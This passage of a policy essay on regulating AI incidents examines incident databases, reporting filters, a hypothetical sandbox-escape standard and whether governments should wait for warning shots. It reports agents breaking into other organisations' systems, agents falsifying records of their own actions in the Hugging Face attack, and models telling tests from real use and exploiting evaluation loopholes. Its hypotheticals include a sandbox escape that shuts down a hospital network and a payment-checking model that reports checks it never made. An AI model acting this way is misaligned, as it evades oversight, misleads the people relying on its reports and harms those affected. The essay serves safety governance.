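No single safeguard would prevent all of these, so they count as different kinds of failure here. Developers were worried enough about at least one of them to act before any disaster. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

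A list of possible failures doesn't show how likely each one is, and the Good-Turing estimate is no use after a single event. The incidents known from 2026 suggest that the next one may well be a repeat, as in other young industries. Agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems. RubyGems and the Australian health portal were both attacked before Hugging Face, so the industry had several failures of one kind before anyone had repaired the cause.

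Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a mismatch for a different reason. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clear AI disaster would almost certainly come from a system much weaker than the superintelligence they fear, which would leave people no chance to recover. This argument depends on their view of how a superintelligence would behave, which no smaller incident can test. But a milder version is reasonable. If a later agent escapes a sandbox that holds today's agents, that is a new kind of failure even if it looks like an earlier escape, because the same safeguard no longer prevents both.

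### What incident databases record

Researchers have collected AI incidents for several years. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three widely cited collections: the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AIAAIC repository. The founders of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation and hoped for a similar gain in safety, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

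Failures do repeat in these records. The AI Incident Database has a category for "variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as events that share similar causes, harms and systems with an earlier incident. The share of variants among new reports would directly test whether the next failure is usually of a new kind. Researchers have more often used the databases to sort incidents into types, as in one review of 321 privacy cases and another of 283 system failures. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted incidents by company and found 39 at Tesla and 36 at Facebook, each about 6% of the AI Incident Database. Some of those must resemble one another, but the totals may also reflect how closely journalists watch famous companies.

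Even a careful count of repeats would depend on what counts as one incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model in many deployments. Suppose a faulty model causes trouble at 1,000 companies, and one unrelated incident happens elsewhere. A database could record these as two incidents with no repeats, or as 1,001 incidents, 999 of them repeats.

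Reporting adds another distortion. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an event and a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and tell somebody. The database's editors must then find the report and decide that it fits their definition. Dramatic and novel events are more likely to pass these filters.

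The effect builds up quickly over six filters. In a hypothetical year with 100 AI failures, 80 are repeats and 20 are new. If a new failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter, it has a 53% chance of passing all six. For a repeat with a 70% chance at each filter, that falls to 12%. The database would contain about 11 new failures and 9 repeats, so new failures would make up more than half of its entries but only 20% of actual failures.

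Databases that rely on news reports, as the OECD's does according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), are especially likely to miss repeated failures. Editors also hide repeats when they merge similar reports into one entry. These databases therefore probably overstate the share of AI failures that are new in kind. How much they overstate it is unknown, and everyday failures may be a poor guide to grave ones.

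### Four measures checked against four other failures

Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test environment and shuts down a regional hospital network for two days. The government writes a standard with four measures:

- Isolation. Developers must test agents on computers with no route to the internet.
- Network monitoring. Developers must watch all traffic on the test network and stop a test if an agent tries to reach an outside address.
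- Incident notice. Developers must tell the government within 48 hours if an agent escapes from a test.
- Outside audit. Once a year, an independent auditor must check the isolation and the monitoring.

This is a sensible response to the hospital case. Four other failures then put it to the test.

In the first case, someone spends a month asking a released model for help with growing and spreading a pathogen. The model is meant to be on the internet, so isolation is irrelevant, and none of the conversation passes through the test network. The developer has no escape to report, and an auditor inspecting the sandbox has no reason to ask how the model answers questions about pathogens. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the user can also run it where nobody can monitor it.

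In the second, a company uses a model to check its payments, and the model hides its mistakes by reporting checks it never made. Isolation does not help because the model already has all the access it needs. The idea behind network monitoring still applies, because a separate record of which files the model opened would contradict its reports. But the standard requires monitoring only during tests. Notice can be given only after somebody spots the problem. In one study of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. People may be slow to doubt a model whose reports are always neat.

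In the third case, a political organisation uses a model to hold private conversations with two million voters, tailoring its arguments to each voter. Each conversation looks like ordinary use. No network alarm would sound, and the campaign may never reach a point where it becomes an incident. Developers could look for large numbers of coordinated accounts, and auditors could check that they do, but the standard includes neither task.

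In the fourth, a developer releases an update that makes its model misread dates when the day comes before the month. Thousands of clinics use the model to book treatment, and all of them receive the fault on the same morning. Quick notice would let the clinics switch the model off, but the standard requires notice only of escapes, and forty-eight hours would also be too long.

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) found a related gap in draft European guidelines, which were based on the assumption that one system would cause an incident in a single occurrence. They point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes, too fast for anyone to meet or file a report.

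As written, none of the four measures would do much about any of the four failures. The table shows what would happen if the government kept the same measures but widened them beyond test environments:

| Measure, once widened | Biological weapon | Deceptive model | Mass persuasion | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No help | Little, since the model needs access to do its work | No help | No help |
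| Monitoring of released models | Some, unless the weights are public | Some, with records the model cannot alter | Some, if accounts are coordinated | Some, if errors are visible |
| Notice of any serious harm or evasion of controls | Yes, after the event | Yes, once someone finds out | Little | Yes, if fast enough |
| Audit of all major risks | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, if auditors check how updates are released |

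Isolation is the most effective measure against another escape but does little to prevent other kinds of failure. Notice and audit requirements can cover nearly all the failures, but only if their wording does not mention sandboxes. The drafters of the invented standard could have broadened both requirements immediately, without knowing which failure would come next.

Broader standards would be harder to enforce. An auditor who understands computer networks may know nothing about pathogens, so the government would need several kinds of specialist. A duty to report "any serious harm" also leaves more room for argument than a duty to report escapes.

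*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a broad reporting duty without a long list. The duty is based on a "national security case", a safety case about threats to the country. Developers would have 24 hours from discovery to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. If a developer had claimed that its model could not help a novice grow a pathogen, it would have to report even a single test that suggested otherwise, whether or not any harm had occurred. The weakness is that the duty would not cover dangers the case had left out.

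### Harder than a reactor, and easier

AI changes faster than banks or reactors. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing coding tasks that take a programmer under ten minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour. They add that new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably.

A numerical threshold can go out of date within a few years. SB 53 requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Institute for Law & AI expects better methods to produce smaller models that outperform today's most advanced ones. It also notes that public information is not enough to tell whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded the threshold. It would prefer a reporting duty that applies to the developer and covers all of that developer's general-purpose models.

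Regulators also have few serious AI incidents to study. The French nuclear operators report thousands of events a year, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that AI developers have no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

The greatest difficulty may be that an AI system, unlike a corroded valve, can react to being inspected. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents falsified the records of their own actions. Bankers have also adapted to rules, as Herstatt's traders did with the cancel key. With AI, both the company and its product may adapt, especially if a standard specifies a fixed test.

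Investigators of an AI failure can run it again, which Chernobyl's investigators could not do. If the developer has kept the model and the test environment, engineers can repeat the test hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time. Suppose an agent escapes in three of 100 runs before a repair and in none of 100 runs after it. If the repair had done nothing and the true rate were still 3%, the chance of seeing no escapes would be only about 5%. If the repair had reduced the rate to 1%, the chance would be about 37%. Engineers can therefore show fairly quickly that a repair has helped, but they need far more runs to show that the problem has gone. These tests also depend on the evidence still existing, which is why the Institute for Law & AI wants developers to preserve it for five years.

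Developers can also test a model for failures that have never happened, as they did with biological weapons in 2025. This is the clearest reason to expect AI standards to be less backward-looking than the Concordat. But test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

Software repairs are also quick. The changes to the RBMK reactors took years and a lot of foreign money, while a developer can change a model on its own servers for every user in a day. But the developer cannot recall a model whose weights it has published. As with the clinics, a bad update also reaches every user quickly.

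### Should governments wait for a warning?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues take no position on which policy to choose.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues against relying on small disasters to win the argument for safety, and says that regulation "cannot be written in blood alone". A contribution to the same discussion adds that people can take a near miss as proof of danger or, since nothing terrible happened, as proof that the danger was exaggerated. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines several possible warning shots, including a pandemic caused by AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none will bring an adequate response. Yudkowsky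 and Soares also want governments to act on the warnings they already have.

These writers all want stricter rules soon, so they have a motive to doubt that waiting will work. Their doubts are still well founded, given how little the makers of the Concordat did about settlement risk after a very public warning. But they need to explain how governments would pass strong rules without a disaster, when Coffee's evidence from finance and the blocked proposals for offshore drilling suggest that they rarely do. Another essay called *Warning shots*, published on LessWrong, suggests that leaders may act early if they believe their own lives are at risk. It draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. The example is not encouraging, because that recognition led governments to build the weapons first and discuss disarmament afterwards.

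Preparation avoids much of this dispute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists questions that researchers could answer now, such as which events might serve as warnings, which past warnings led to effective change, and how officials can learn the right lessons in an emergency. Experts could also write the broad version of the hospital standard before an incident occurs. If legislators in a hurry turn to whatever text is ready, as Romano argues, it matters a great deal who has prepared that text and how broad it is.

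Revision can then address what the first version missed. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report near misses, along with anything else they consider important for public safety, health or national security. If developers are candid, these reports could reveal early signs of a failure that no list includes. The institute would also let California's emergency office add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation, without waiting for a new law. An agency with this power could have started drafting a rule as soon as the July attack became public. Under the proposal, the office could add to the categories set by law but not remove any, so companies could not use the regulatory process to get the original ones dropped.
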